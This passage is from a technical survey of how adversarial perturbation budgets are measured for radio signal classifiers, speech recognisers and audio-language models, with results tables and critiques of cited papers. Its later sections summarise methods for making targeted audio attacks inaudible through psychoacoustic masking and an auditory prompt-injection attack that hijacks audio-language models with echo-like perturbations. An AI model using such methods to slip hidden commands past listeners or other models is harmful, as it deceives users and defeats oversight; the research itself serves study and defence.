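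With such a radius, a perturbation reaches the stated power only if every entry is at its limit, and PGD can leave some entries smaller. If a quarter of them ended at zero and the rest at the limit, the actual SPR would be 1.2 dB higher than stated. The L_∞ ball also excludes perturbations that concentrate the same power in fewer samples. The accuracy figures therefore cover only some of the attacks possible at each SPR, and an attacker limited only by total power might do more damage.

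The main experiment used RML2018.01a, a harder dataset with 24 modulation schemes, 1,024 samples per example and SNRs from −20 to 30 dB. Maroto and colleagues tested both Flowers and colleagues' network and a larger ResNet, a deep convolutional network. They used 7 PGD steps for each training example and 20 for each test example.

| Network | Training attack | No attack | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
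| Flowers network | none | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Flowers network | 20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| Flowers network | 15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| ResNet | none | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet | 20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| ResNet | 15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

The ResNet's accuracy without an attack is only 60.8%, partly because many test signals are much weaker than their noise. Training at 20 dB reduces the accuracy lost to the attack from 43.1 percentage points to 3.6, but it also lowers accuracy without an attack by 24.7 points. A receiver given a mixture of clean signals and 20 dB attacks would therefore benefit from this training only if more than about 63% of its inputs were attacked. For the Flowers network the threshold is about 29%, because it had less accuracy to lose.

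A stronger training attack does not always help. The Flowers network resists all three attacks better after training at 15 dB than at 20 dB, but the ResNet does worse in every column, including the one for 15 dB attacks. Maroto and colleagues conclude that the training SPR needs tuning like any other setting.

Some of the errors at 20 dB may be unavoidable, because Maroto and colleagues observed that a perturbation of this size can change the underlying modulation of 16-QAM and 64-QAM signals.

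The figures also average over very different conditions. If "signal power" excludes noise, an SPR of 20 dB corresponds to a PNR of −40 dB for the noisiest signals and 10 dB for the cleanest. If it means the power of the recorded input, the perturbation is always 20 dB below signal and noise combined, which makes it about as strong as the signal itself at an SNR of −20 dB. Readers need to know which definition a published SPR uses to reproduce the attack on noisy data.

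Maroto and colleagues repeated the tests, adding Gaussian noise at an SNR of 20 dB after the attack to imitate transmission. For the ResNet without special training, accuracy under the 20 dB attack rose from 17.7% to 25.1%. For the ResNet trained at 20 dB, it barely changed, from 32.5% to 32.8%. The attack was weaker but still effective, even though the attacker had not accounted for the noise.

### Stated and enforced budgets in recent work

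Several papers from 2025 and 2026 describe the budget one way and enforce it another. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025) studies modulation classifiers that face both unfamiliar attacks and a change of dataset. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks on systems that recognise individual transmitters by small imperfections in their hardware. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passes each signal through a denoising network before classifying it. The table compares these papers with two recent ones from the previous section.

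| Work | Budget in the description | Limit in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | PNR | L_2 radius, from the average norm of the training signals |
| Owfi and colleagues | L_p norm, with L_2 named as the most common in wireless work | mixed; three of the five attacks take sign steps |
| Ma and colleagues | PSR | sign steps on a spectrogram for FGSM and PGD |
| Liu and colleagues | smallest L_2 norm | L_∞ radius of 0.16 for adversarial training |
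| Zhai and colleagues | ratio of transmitted energies | the same ratio, by rescaling |

Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that rejects suspicious signals. They set its threshold so that it rejected 10% of the clean signals it classified correctly. Against a universal perturbation at an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB, the defended network was almost 20% more accurate than an undefended one. They designed the perturbation with full knowledge of the defence, which is a fairer test than reusing an attack designed for the undefended network.

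#### Error rates without a power level

Owfi and colleagues trained classifiers on RML2016.10a and tested them on RML2018.01a, using seven modulation schemes selected from both datasets. They generated attacks from 55 combinations of an attack method and a substitute network, and kept five for the final test. A classifier with no prior training had an error rate of 85.7%, the same as random guessing among seven classes. Prior training on clean signals lowered the error rate to 79.6%, ordinary adversarial training to 66.0%, and the team's own training method to 53.6%. Adapting the classifier trained with the team's method on ten labelled examples per class from RML2018.01a lowered its error rate to 39.1%.

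These figures rank the training methods, but Owfi and colleagues give neither an ε nor a power ratio for the attacks, so a reader can't tell whether the perturbations were far below the noise or as strong as the signal. The change of dataset also causes some of the errors, so the figures do not measure the harm from the perturbations alone.

#### A power ratio on a spectrogram

Ma and colleagues collected signals from ten LoRa devices, low-power radios for connected sensors. A convolutional network identified the correct transmitter for 97.6% of the signals. PGD at an SPR of 30 dB reduced this to 5.2%, while Gaussian noise of equal power had hardly any effect.

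The paper also gives a PGD success rate of 96.2% at an SPR of 54 dB, where the perturbation has about 250 times less power than at 30 dB. This is hard to reconcile with the remaining accuracy of 5.2% at 30 dB, which means a success rate of 94.8%. Ma and colleagues say that success increases with perturbation power, so the rate should be higher at 30 dB than at 54 dB. One of the two figures, or its power level, may be wrong.

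Making the network classify signals as coming from a chosen device took more power. With PGD, it identified 21.3% of the signals as the target device at an SPR of 30 dB, 71.6% at 25 dB and about 98.9% at 5 dB. Universal perturbations levelled off at a success rate of 90% because, at high power, they made the network attribute every signal to the same device, which was correct for one device in ten.

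All these ratios compare the power of the perturbation with that of the input after the receiver has converted the signal into a channel-insensitive spectrogram. Ma and colleagues add the perturbation directly to this spectrogram. They write that a higher PSR requires more transmit power, but they do not calculate the transmitted ratio. An attacker would have to find a waveform that produces the desired spectrogram, and one may not exist, because not every array of numbers is the spectrogram of a signal. An SPR of 30 dB in this experiment is therefore not comparable with 30 dB in an attack on IQ samples.

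#### An image range for radio samples

Liu and colleagues tested their denoiser on the signals in RML2018.01a with an SNR of 10 dB and compared it with a classifier trained against PGD at an L_∞ radius of 0.16. In relative terms, the denoiser improved accuracy by at least 20.58% under PGD attacks and by 10.20% on clean signals. A relative improvement of 20.58% would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 60%, for example.

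Converting the radius into an SPR requires the scale of the signals. If their average power is 1, a radius of 0.16 gives a minimum SPR of 12.9 dB. But Liu and colleagues also require every entry of x + δ to lie between 0 and 1, a range that suits pixels but not IQ samples, which are normally both positive and negative. The condition may be left over from image research. If they did rescale the samples, the same radius could be a much larger perturbation. For example, mapping values between −3 and 3 onto the range from 0 to 1 divides them by 6, so a radius of 0.16 would be 0.96 in the original units. The minimum SPR for a signal with an original power of 1 would then be −2.7 dB.

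The defence needed more denoising against stronger perturbations from a given gradient attack, but more denoising also damaged clean signals. Liu and colleagues chose one fixed setting for all their tests, so the range of attack strengths they tested affects how good that setting appears.

#### Equal transmitted energy

Zhai and colleagues enforce the same budget they describe. If the attacker's waveform has too much energy, they scale the whole waveform down to the limit by a single factor. This is projection onto an L_2 ball, with the radius taken from the energy of the base station's pilots. One of their attacks is a version of PGD that uses scaled gradients instead of signs. Each step is 0.2 times the radius long and is followed by the projection.

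They measure damage as the error in the channel that the base station reconstructs, relative to the energy of the true channel. The following values, converted from decibels, are for an attacker with a strong direct path to the phone, at a transmitted SPR of 4 dB.

| Attack | Relative error at the base station |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Gaussian interference | 9% |
| Random symbols aimed at the phone | 36% |
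| PGD against the phone's own estimate | 66% |
| PGD against the final reconstruction | 115% |
| Neural-network generator | 121% |

Gaussian interference with 40% of the pilots' energy did almost no harm, but the two attacks designed for the final reconstruction raised its error above 100%, the error with no estimate at all. At equal energy, PGD against the phone's own estimate produced a larger error at the phone than PGD against the final reconstruction, but a smaller one at the base station.

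An energy limit also does not account for what the attacker knows. In a test without a direct path to the phone, a generator that used only average channel statistics caused a 14% error at an SPR of 4 dB. When Zhai and colleagues designed the attack for the exact channel, the error rose to 134% with no increase in transmitted energy.

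## Whether a small power ratio means a harmless or hidden change

A power ratio measures how strong a perturbation is, but researchers often treat a low ratio as evidence that the perturbation is hidden or harmless. Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation nearly imperceptible to a receiver if its PNR is at most 1, or 0 dB. Anyone who scores a classifier on perturbed signals also assumes that the perturbation does not change the correct label. Both assumptions can be wrong at ratios common in radio papers.

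### Detecting a perturbation at the noise level

Suppose a receiver records 128 complex samples of Gaussian noise with a known average power of 1. The measured power of a block varies around 1, with a variance of 2/N for N real samples (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016, *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*). The 128 complex samples contain 256 real values, so the variance is 1/128 and the standard deviation is 1/√128, or about 9%.

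Under these conditions, a perturbation at the noise level (a PNR of 1) is easy to detect. It doubles the expected power, raising it about 11 standard deviations above the expected power of noise alone. A receiver that raised an alarm whenever the measured power exceeded 1.4 would give a false alarm on fewer than one noise block in 10,000 and would miss the perturbation just as rarely.

Longer recordings make detection easier still. At a PNR of −10 dB, the perturbation adds 10% to the power, which is barely more than one standard deviation for 128 samples but 11 standard deviations for 12,800. The weakest detectable power therefore falls in proportion to 1/√n. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) proves a related result for hidden messages, the square root law, under which a sender can hide only about √n bits in n samples of Gaussian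 noise. If the sender sends more, either the observer detects the transmission almost without error or the intended receiver cannot decode it. *Structural Limits of Soft Fusion in Multi-Warden Covert Communication* (2026) also starts from this law for an observer with accurate noise statistics. No fixed PNR can therefore mark the limit of detection, because that limit depends on how long the perturbation lasts.

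The calculation assumes that the receiver has removed the legitimate signal. At an SNR of 10 dB, the signal has ten times the noise power, so a perturbation with a PNR of 1 raises the total received power from 11 to 12 times the noise power. In free space, moving the transmitter about 5% closer would cause the same increase. A receiver that can decode the message can rebuild the transmitted waveform, subtract it and examine what remains. An eavesdropper still trying to identify the modulation scheme cannot easily do this, so Sadeghi and Larsson's threshold is more plausible for the eavesdropper.

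### Uncertainty about the noise level

The calculation also assumes that the receiver knows the noise power exactly. He et al. point out that calibration errors and changes in temperature or surroundings make some uncertainty almost unavoidable. In one of their models, the true noise power lies between 1/ρ and ρ times its nominal value.

If the noise power is uncertain by 1 dB in each direction, it lies between 0.79 and 1.26 times its nominal value. Adding a perturbation as strong as the nominal noise raises the total power to between 1.79 and 2.26 times that value. The two ranges do not overlap, so a receiver with enough samples can still detect the perturbation without error.

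With 3 dB of uncertainty, the range is 0.5 to 2 without the perturbation and 1.5 to 3 with it. Earlier work would have counted this perturbation as hidden, because it applied the condition

perturbation power < (ρ − 1/ρ) × nominal noise power,

and the right-hand side is 1.5 times the nominal noise power when ρ = 2. He and colleagues object that this condition assumes the noise level that is worst for the detector. A cautious designer of a detector should plan for that case, but someone who claims that a transmission is hidden should not count on it.

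They average over the possible noise levels instead. If the level is equally likely to be anywhere in the 3 dB range on a decibel scale, a threshold of 1.5 catches every perturbation whose power equals the nominal noise power, but it also gives false alarms in 21% of cases. The false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 90%, close to the 100% of blind guessing, only if the perturbation has no more than about 7% of the nominal noise power, a PNR of −11 dB. A PNR of 0 dB is therefore a poor threshold for "imperceptible", even with considerable uncertainty about the noise.

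*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that an observer can also reduce its uncertainty by measuring the noise accurately during quiet periods, even without knowing when a transmission might start. This fails if the interference changes between the quiet period and the transmission, for example because another device varies its power or fading is strong.

Some detectors do not need to know the noise power. Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016), in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing*, study one that compares the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the received samples' covariance matrix, which describes how the samples vary together. They prove that uncertainty about the noise's correlation structure still creates an "SNR wall", a signal-to-noise ratio below which the detector is unreliable no matter how many samples it has.

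### Equal power and different shapes

A measurement of total power ignores the perturbation's shape, which may reveal the perturbation even when its power does not. Universal perturbations are particularly vulnerable to this because the attacker adds the same vector to every signal. A receiver that already knows the exact vector can multiply the samples by the vector's conjugate and add up the results. At a PNR of −10 dB, with the signal removed and the timing and phase known, the sum over 128 samples is about 5 standard deviations from its noise-only average, compared with only 1.1 for the power measurement.

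A perturbation can also stand out because it appears where the signal should be absent. BPSK carries its data in the in-phase channel, so the quadrature channel is nearly empty in a well-aligned recording. Flowers and colleagues plotted a BPSK signal after an FGSM attack at an SPR of 10 dB. Because FGSM changes I and Q values equally, half of the perturbation's energy went into the quadrature channel. It formed a clear box shape there but was harder to distinguish in the in-phase channel. The plot has no channel noise to obscure the boxes. A perturbation of equal power confined to the in-phase channel would have left the quadrature channel empty.

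#### Energy outside the signal's band

Later papers add limits on a perturbation's frequency content. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification*, define the out-of-spectrum energy ratio as

10 log₁₀(perturbation energy outside the signal's band / total perturbation energy).

They measured it for three standard attacks, FGSM, PGD and a universal perturbation, and found that between a quarter and a third of the energy was outside the band, a ratio of about −6 to −5 dB. With their sampling rate and band definition, white noise would have three quarters of its energy outside the band, or −1.2 dB. The ratio does not depend on the perturbation's strength, so it can supplement a power limit but not replace it.

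Zhang and colleagues also report a "fitting difference" as a measure of signal quality. It divides the energy of the perturbation by the energy of the signal after subtracting the signal's mean. For a signal with a mean of zero, it equals the inverse of SPR, with SPR expressed as a plain number, so it adds no information about shape.

*Dual-Domain Constraints* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrowband perturbation-to-signal ratio, which compares the power of the perturbation and the signal after both have passed through the receiver's filter. In the paper's test, every attack had a signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) of 20 dB before filtering. For FGSM, the filter raised the SPR to 21.6 dB, so the perturbation lost about 30% of its power relative to the signal. The share of signals that FGSM caused the classifier to get wrong fell from 92% to 41%. The lost components probably affected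 the classifier more than their share of the power suggests.

The narrowband ratio measures how much of the perturbation reaches the classifier, but Wen and colleagues interpret a higher ratio as better concealment. A perturbation can pass through the filter and still be easy to detect, as the quadrature channel of the BPSK signal shows. The ratio also depends on the filter, so a published value means little without the filter's bandwidth.

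#### Spectral shape as a separate requirement

Low power, few bit errors and an unchanged spectrum are different requirements. In *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks*, DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley (2020) trained a neural network to alter QPSK signals. In one version they penalised only the perturbation's power, and in another only its effect on the intended receiver. The two versions gave the same bit error rates and classifier accuracy. But penalising power produced a perturbation whose spectrum was shaped like the signal's, while penalising only the effect on the receiver left substantial energy outside the main band.

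They then tried penalties based on the Fourier transforms of the signal and the perturbation. A mean squared error hardly improved on the power penalty, perhaps because of Parseval's theorem. The squared difference between the complex transforms of a clean and a perturbed signal sums to the perturbation's energy, which the power penalty already measures. A Huber penalty, which grows more slowly for large differences, kept more of the perturbation within the band but increased the bit error rate. A limit on spectral shape therefore has to treat frequencies differently instead of summing squared differences over all of them.

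### Perturbations that change the correct label

People can judge whether a perturbed image's original label is still correct. When the label is a signal's modulation scheme, it could mean either the scheme the transmitter used or the scheme that best explains the received samples. A perturbation can change the correct label only under the second definition.

Maroto and colleagues use the second definition when they write that a perturbation at an SPR of 20 dB is too strong for 16-QAM and 64-QAM and can change the underlying modulation. No defence could then do better than chance at telling the two apart. They were describing a network they had trained on adversarial examples from RML2016.10a. The network might have confused the two schemes for other reasons, but the geometry of the symbols supports their explanation.

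Each modulation scheme represents its symbols as a fixed set of points in the I/Q plane. If the average symbol energy is 1, an SPR of 20 dB corresponds to an error of about 0.1 per symbol. A receiver that picks the nearest point makes a mistake when the error moves a symbol more than halfway to a neighbouring point. The distance between neighbouring points varies greatly between schemes.

| Scheme | Half the spacing between neighbouring points | Error of 0.1 as a share of it | SPR at which the error is 20% of it |
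|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1 | 10% | 14 dB |
| QPSK | 0.707 | 14% | 17 dB |
| 16-QAM | 0.316 | 32% | 24 dB |
| 64-QAM | 0.154 | 65% | 30 dB |

An error of 0.1 is below half the spacing even for 64-QAM, so it would not by itself make a receiver decode the wrong symbol. A smaller error can be enough to change the apparent modulation scheme. With little noise and a known amplitude, the best classifier chooses the scheme whose points are closest to the received symbols. The RMS distance from a 16-QAM point to the nearest 64-QAM point is 0.197. Moving every 16-QAM symbol halfway to that point takes an RMS error of 0.098 (an SPR of 20.1 dB) and leaves the symbols equally close to both schemes. The same change from 64-QAM towards 16-QAM takes slightly more power (an SPR of 19.2 dB). The 20 dB budget is therefore close to the point where the correct answer becomes ambiguous. Noise shifts this point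 somewhat in favour of 16-QAM, because 64-QAM spreads its probability over four times as many points.

A recording may also be too short to identify its modulation scheme with certainty, even without an attack. A 128-sample example with eight samples per symbol contains only 16 symbols, so a 64-QAM example can show at most 16 of the scheme's 64 points.

Mistakes on QPSK at the same SPR are harder to justify. In another experiment, Maroto and colleagues used FGSM at 20 dB to push a network towards classifying signals as BPSK. Against an adversarially trained network, the perturbation moved QPSK symbols visibly towards the BPSK points, but the network still classified the signal correctly. The ordinary network misclassified the signal after a smaller shift. This mistake reflects a weakness of the network, because a classifier that compares received symbols with the possible points would not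 make it.

#### A ratio for each class

Maroto and colleagues suggest setting a separate SPR for each class, based on the modulation schemes the classifier must distinguish, but leave the rule for future work. One possible rule limits the error for each scheme to the same percentage of half its spacing. The last column of the table uses 20%, which makes the limit for 64-QAM 16 dB stricter than the limit for BPSK.

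Such a rule would explain some of the differences in vulnerability between schemes. In the two individual signals that Flowers and colleagues examined, 16-QAM failed at an SPR about 15 dB higher than BPSK. The difference in spacing explains 10 dB of that gap, and the rest may come from the network or the choice of examples.

The rule would also have to depend on the list of candidate schemes. If a classifier never has to recognise 64-QAM, a perturbation that makes 16-QAM resemble it does not make the label ambiguous. Separate limits make a test fairer, but they do not describe a real attacker, who has no reason to use less power against 64-QAM.

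### Bit error rate as a budget

A budget can limit the damage to a signal's purpose instead of the perturbation's size. When a transmitter must confuse an eavesdropper's classifier while still reaching its intended receiver, the natural budget is a maximum bit error rate at that receiver. This limit does not apply to an attacker who transmits from a separate device and does not care whether the message arrives.

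To measure both sides of this trade-off, Flowers and colleagues added FGSM perturbations to signals at the transmitter, simulated channel noise, and recorded the intended receiver's bit error rate and the eavesdropper's classification accuracy. They ran 10,000 trials at each noise level and assumed the intended receiver was perfectly synchronised. The SNR in these results is E_s/N_0.

With BPSK at an SPR of 4 dB, classification accuracy fell to about 0% with no noticeable effect on the bit error rate, but only at an SNR above 15 dB. At an SNR of 10 dB, the transmitter needed about 4 dB more power to keep its original bit error rate. A weaker perturbation, with an SPR of 8 dB, required only about 2 dB more power, but the eavesdropper still classified 20% of the signals correctly at an SNR of 10 dB. For QPSK, reducing the accuracy below 20% required about 4 dB more power.

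The trade-off was worse for schemes with closely spaced points. With 8PSK, which has eight points on a circle, bit errors appeared even without noise once the SPR was 8 dB or lower, because the error at 8 dB is about 0.40 and half the distance between neighbouring points is only 0.38. With 16-QAM and no noise, about 16% of bits were wrong at an SPR of 4 dB and 25% at 0 dB. In many cases, these strong perturbations harmed the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper. At the same bit error rate, the eavesdropper was less accurate on unperturbed noisy signals than on perturbed ones.

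A bit-error budget is harder to enforce than a norm. A receiver decides whether each bit is 0 or 1, and a tiny change in the signal usually leaves that decision the same, so the error rate gives an attack algorithm no useful gradient. Hameed and colleagues estimate a gradient from random trial changes to the signal. *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks* (DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley, 2020) multiplies the bit error rate by the distance between the original and perturbed symbols. The distance supplies a gradient, and the bit error rate sets its weight. If a batch contains no bit errors, the product is zero, however far the symbols have moved.

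DelVecchio and colleagues therefore add a separate penalty on the perturbation's power relative to the signal's. They also rescale each transmitted signal to an average symbol power of 1, because without a power limit a transmitter could offset the errors caused by its perturbation by transmitting more strongly.

The perturbation size a bit-error budget allows also depends on how the receiver corrects errors. DelVecchio and colleagues tested a Hamming (7,4) code, which sends seven bits for every four bits of data and can correct one wrong bit in each group of seven. They trained one perturbation network with the code and another without it. For QPSK, the network trained with the code reached a bit error rate of one in a thousand at an SNR 1.5 to 2 dB lower than the other network. The same perturbation can therefore exceed a bit-error budget at one receiver and stay within it at another, even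 with identical signal and noise powers.

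## Relative budgets for audio and body signals

Speech recordings and medical signals, like radio signals, have an arbitrary scale, because microphone gain or the contact between electrode and skin changes the size of every sample. Researchers in these fields therefore tend to measure a perturbation relative to the recording. Unlike with radio signals, people often listen to the speech and doctors often read the heart tracings, so researchers also tend to ask people whether they notice the perturbation.

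### Peak-relative decibels

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered speech recordings so that DeepSpeech, a speech-recognition network, transcribed them as sentences of the attacker's choice. They kept the L_∞ norm from image research but expressed it relative to the recording:

dB_x(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max |δ_i|) − 20 log₁₀(max |x_i|).

If the largest sample is 10,000 and the largest change is 100, the result is 40 − 80 = −40 dB. Lower values mean a quieter perturbation relative to the recording. Amplifying the altered recording does not change the result, because both peaks grow by the same factor. Although the result is in decibels, it is a ratio of peaks, not powers.

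The researchers took 100 clips from a public speech collection, chose ten wrong transcriptions for each, and made DeepSpeech produce all 1,000 without a single wrong character. The mean distortion was −31 dB, so the largest change was about 2.8% of the clip's peak. The 95% interval ran from −15 dB (18% of the peak) to −45 dB (0.6%). Other tasks needed more or less distortion:

| Task | Mean peak-relative level |
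|---|---|
| Chosen sentence, starting from speech | −31 dB |
| The same, with an improved loss function | −38 dB |
| Chosen sentence, starting from classical music | −20 dB |
| Text at 50 characters per second, the network's maximum | −18 dB |
| No transcription at all | below −45 dB |

The −38 dB result is reliable only if DeepSpeech uses its simplest way of turning probabilities into text. Attacks needed about 10 dB more distortion to survive added random noise and about 15 dB more to survive MP3 compression.

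Carlini and Wagner capped the perturbation's peak level at a value τ and minimised its energy plus the transcription loss within that cap. They then lowered τ and repeated the search until it failed. Minimising the peak directly worked poorly because the search tended to oscillate around a solution.

Other speech papers state the limit in raw sample values, which go up to 32,768 in a 16-bit recording. *WaveGuard* (2021), which proposes a defence for speech recognisers, lists limits of 100 and 400 from earlier attacks and starts its own tests at 500, which it calls "fairly perceptible". A change of 500 is 26 dB below a recording peak of 10,000 but only 12 dB below a peak of 2,000, so the paper also reports the change's level relative to the peak.

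One weakness of a peak-relative limit is that the loudest sample sets the scale for the whole clip. If someone drops a book during a quiet sentence and the noise peaks at ten times the amplitude of the speech, the same decibel limit allows a perturbation ten times larger throughout the sentence.

### A click and a hiss

Peak level and SPR, the power ratio that radio researchers use, can rank two perturbations in opposite orders. Suppose a one-second recording has 16,000 samples, a peak of 1 and an RMS of 0.1, so its energy is 160. A click that changes 16 consecutive samples by 0.1 each has an energy of 0.16, which gives an SPR of 30 dB. A steady hiss that changes every sample by 0.01, up or down at random, has a lower peak than the click but is the larger perturbation by SPR, because its energy is 1.6 and its SPR is 20 dB.

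| Measure | Click | Hiss |
|---|---|---|
| Peak-relative level | −20 dB | −40 dB |
| Energy | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| SPR | 30 dB | 20 dB |

By peak level, the hiss is 20 dB weaker than the click. By SPR, it is 10 dB stronger.

In the same recording, a perturbation at −31 dB can have an SPR well below 31 dB, because speech spends most of its time far below its peak. If the perturbation moved every sample by the full 2.8% of the speech's peak, the SPR would be only 11 dB. Real perturbations move many samples by less than their maximum, so their SPR would be higher.

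Speech papers do not all use decibels in the same way. *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) defines distortion as ten times the logarithm of a ratio of sound intensities, which is closer to a power ratio. The numerator in its formula is the intensity of the altered recording, not of the perturbation. As written, the formula would give almost 0 dB for any small change, so the clearly negative values the paper describes probably refer to the perturbation alone.

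### Masking thresholds

How audible a click or hiss is depends on the other sounds in the recording, since a loud sound can hide a quieter one at a nearby frequency. MP3 compression relies on this effect, called masking, to discard sound that listeners would not hear. A psychoacoustic budget also uses masking. It replaces the single limit with a threshold for each frequency band at each moment, calculated from the recording.

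*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) splits the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and measures the power in each of 1,025 frequency bins. It sets the strongest bin to 96 dB and measures the perturbation on the same scale. The strongest local peaks in the spectrum act as maskers, each raising the hearing threshold around its frequency. The combined threshold also includes the quietest sound a person can hear in silence. At 16,000 samples per second, with a new window every 512 samples, this gives about 32,000 thresholds per second of speech.

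The attack adds a penalty to the transcription loss:

penalty = average over bins of max(perturbation level − masking threshold, 0).

Suppose the threshold is 50 dB next to a loud vowel frequency and 20 dB in a quiet band. A perturbation at 45 dB beside the vowel frequency incurs no penalty, while one at 25 dB in the quiet band is penalised for exceeding its threshold by 5 dB. The first has 100 times the power of the second, so an SPR limit could wrongly reject the first and accept the second.

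Unlike a hard limit, a penalty lets the search exceed a masking threshold if that helps produce the target sentence. Qin and colleagues first used an L_∞ limit to find a small perturbation that worked. They then replaced that limit with the masking penalty, raising its weight while the attack succeeded and lowering it when the attack failed. Masking budgets depend on an assumed playback volume, because the threshold in silence is an absolute sound level. A listener who turns the volume up may hear noise that the masking model treats as inaudible.

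In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) took their thresholds from MP3 compression and added a tolerance λ, the number of decibels by which a change may exceed the threshold. At each step they scaled down the gradient in bins where the change was close to this limit and set it to zero where the change had reached it. They attacked Kaldi, a speech-recognition toolkit. The table gives results for speech after 500 steps. The word error rate compares Kaldi's output with the attacker's target sentence, so a low rate means a successful attack. The rate can exceed 100% if the output contains extra words.

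| Tolerance λ | Word error rate | Average excess over hearing thresholds | SPR of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no thresholds | 2.1% | 10.1 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB | 21.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB | 19.4 dB |

Tightening the tolerance from 20 dB to 0 dB reduced the excess over the thresholds but also lowered the SPR, so the perturbation had more power but was less audible according to the model of hearing. Even at 0 dB, the excess did not reach zero, because changing one bin also affects neighbouring bins. The printed formula for the excess has the wrong sign and gives the margin below the threshold, but the paper's explanation and results are consistent with the excess.

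With a tolerance of 0 dB, the attack could still succeed, given enough steps and sentences of a suitable length. Of 100 trials with music, it did not succeed within 5,000 steps in nine. With speech and a tolerance of 40 dB, it failed twice.

### Listening tests

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and dropped three who failed simple control questions. Each person took one of three tests, wore headphones, and could replay clips freely.

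| Question | Original | Attack with masking | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of two clips is more natural? (chose the original over this one) | 50% if guessing | 66% | 82% |
| Are this clip and the original identical? (yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Masking made the noise much harder to detect. People heard noise in the masked clips about as often as in untouched ones, and the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. As with images, people noticed the change more easily when they could compare it with the original, which they preferred two-thirds of the time.

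Listeners' answers also depend on which other clips they hear. In a second round, Qin and colleagues tested attacks designed to survive echoes in simulated rooms, which need much larger perturbations. Listeners reported noise in 83% of these clips even with masking, and in 100% without it. They reported noise in only 6% of the original clips, down from 19% in the first round, probably because the obvious noise in the other clips changed what they considered noisy.

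Schönherr and colleagues had 22 people transcribe original and altered audio clips, and the average word error rates were 12.59% and 12.61%, respectively. Nobody recognised any speech in the perturbation when it was played alone. These results show that listeners could understand the original words but not the hidden command. They don't show that the perturbation was inaudible, because a listener can transcribe a sentence perfectly and still hear hiss behind it.

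In their second test, thirty people rated the sound quality of altered clips of speech, music and birdsong against the originals on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers later excluded three of the raters. Clips from attacks that used hearing thresholds scored significantly higher than clips from attacks that didn't, but the originals usually scored higher still. Listeners often rated the altered clips above 80 and close to the original in only one of the nine sets, a recording of birds.

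### Budgets for audio-language models

Audio-language models take recordings and text as input, and answer questions about the recordings or follow spoken instructions. Several recent attacks on these models set a fixed numerical limit on the perturbation and check the sound quality afterwards, although psychoacoustic methods are available.

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) tests ε values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If these are L_∞ limits on samples scaled between −1 and 1, even the smallest allows changes of up to 20% of full scale, or −14 dB for a recording that reaches full scale. That is far looser than Carlini and Wagner's mean of −31 dB. The paper reports that STOI, a computed speech intelligibility score that equals 1 for an undistorted copy, stayed above 0.59. Listeners recognised the content of every clip. Like Schönherr and colleagues' transcription test, this shows that the words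 remained recognisable but doesn't show whether listeners could hear the noise.

*SoundBreak* (2026) attacks only the soundtrack of models that process sound, video and text together. On VideoLLaMA2, the success rate was 49.2% with a budget of 0.3 and 73.51% with 1.0, though larger budgets did not always raise the success rate. If samples range from −1 to 1, an L_∞ budget of 1.0 would let an attacker replace any sample with silence, so the budget alone would be almost no guide to audibility. The paper measures perceptual distortion separately and reports that some highly effective attacks caused little distortion.

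In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker instead shapes the perturbation to resemble reverberation, the echoes of a room, starting from a real room's response and limiting it to 0.2 seconds. Echoes scale with the sound that causes them, so the perturbation gets louder or quieter with the recording. The paper reports SPR (under the name SNR) and mel-cepstral distance, which compares the broad shape of two sound spectra. SPR can be misleading for echoes. A single echo at half the recording's amplitude has an SPR of about 6 dB, a very strong perturbation by radio standards, but a listener may just think that the speaker is in a different room.

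Another difficulty is that some speech recognisers take raw samples and others take spectrograms. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) points out that a perturbation can look small in one form and stand out in the other.

### The scale of heart, muscle and brain signals

Electrodes on the skin record electrical signals from the heart (electrocardiogram, ECG), the muscles (electromyogram, EMG) and the brain (electroencephalogram, EEG). The voltage depends on the tissue between the source and the electrode, which differs from person to person, and on how well the electrode touches the skin. Muscle signals also grow with effort, reaching about 1.5 millivolts RMS. Brain signals are in the microvolt range, 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

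The same absolute limit would therefore allow very different relative changes in different signals. A change of 10 microvolts in every sample gives an SPR of 40 dB in a muscle signal of 1 millivolt RMS, but 0 dB in a brain signal of 10 microvolts RMS.

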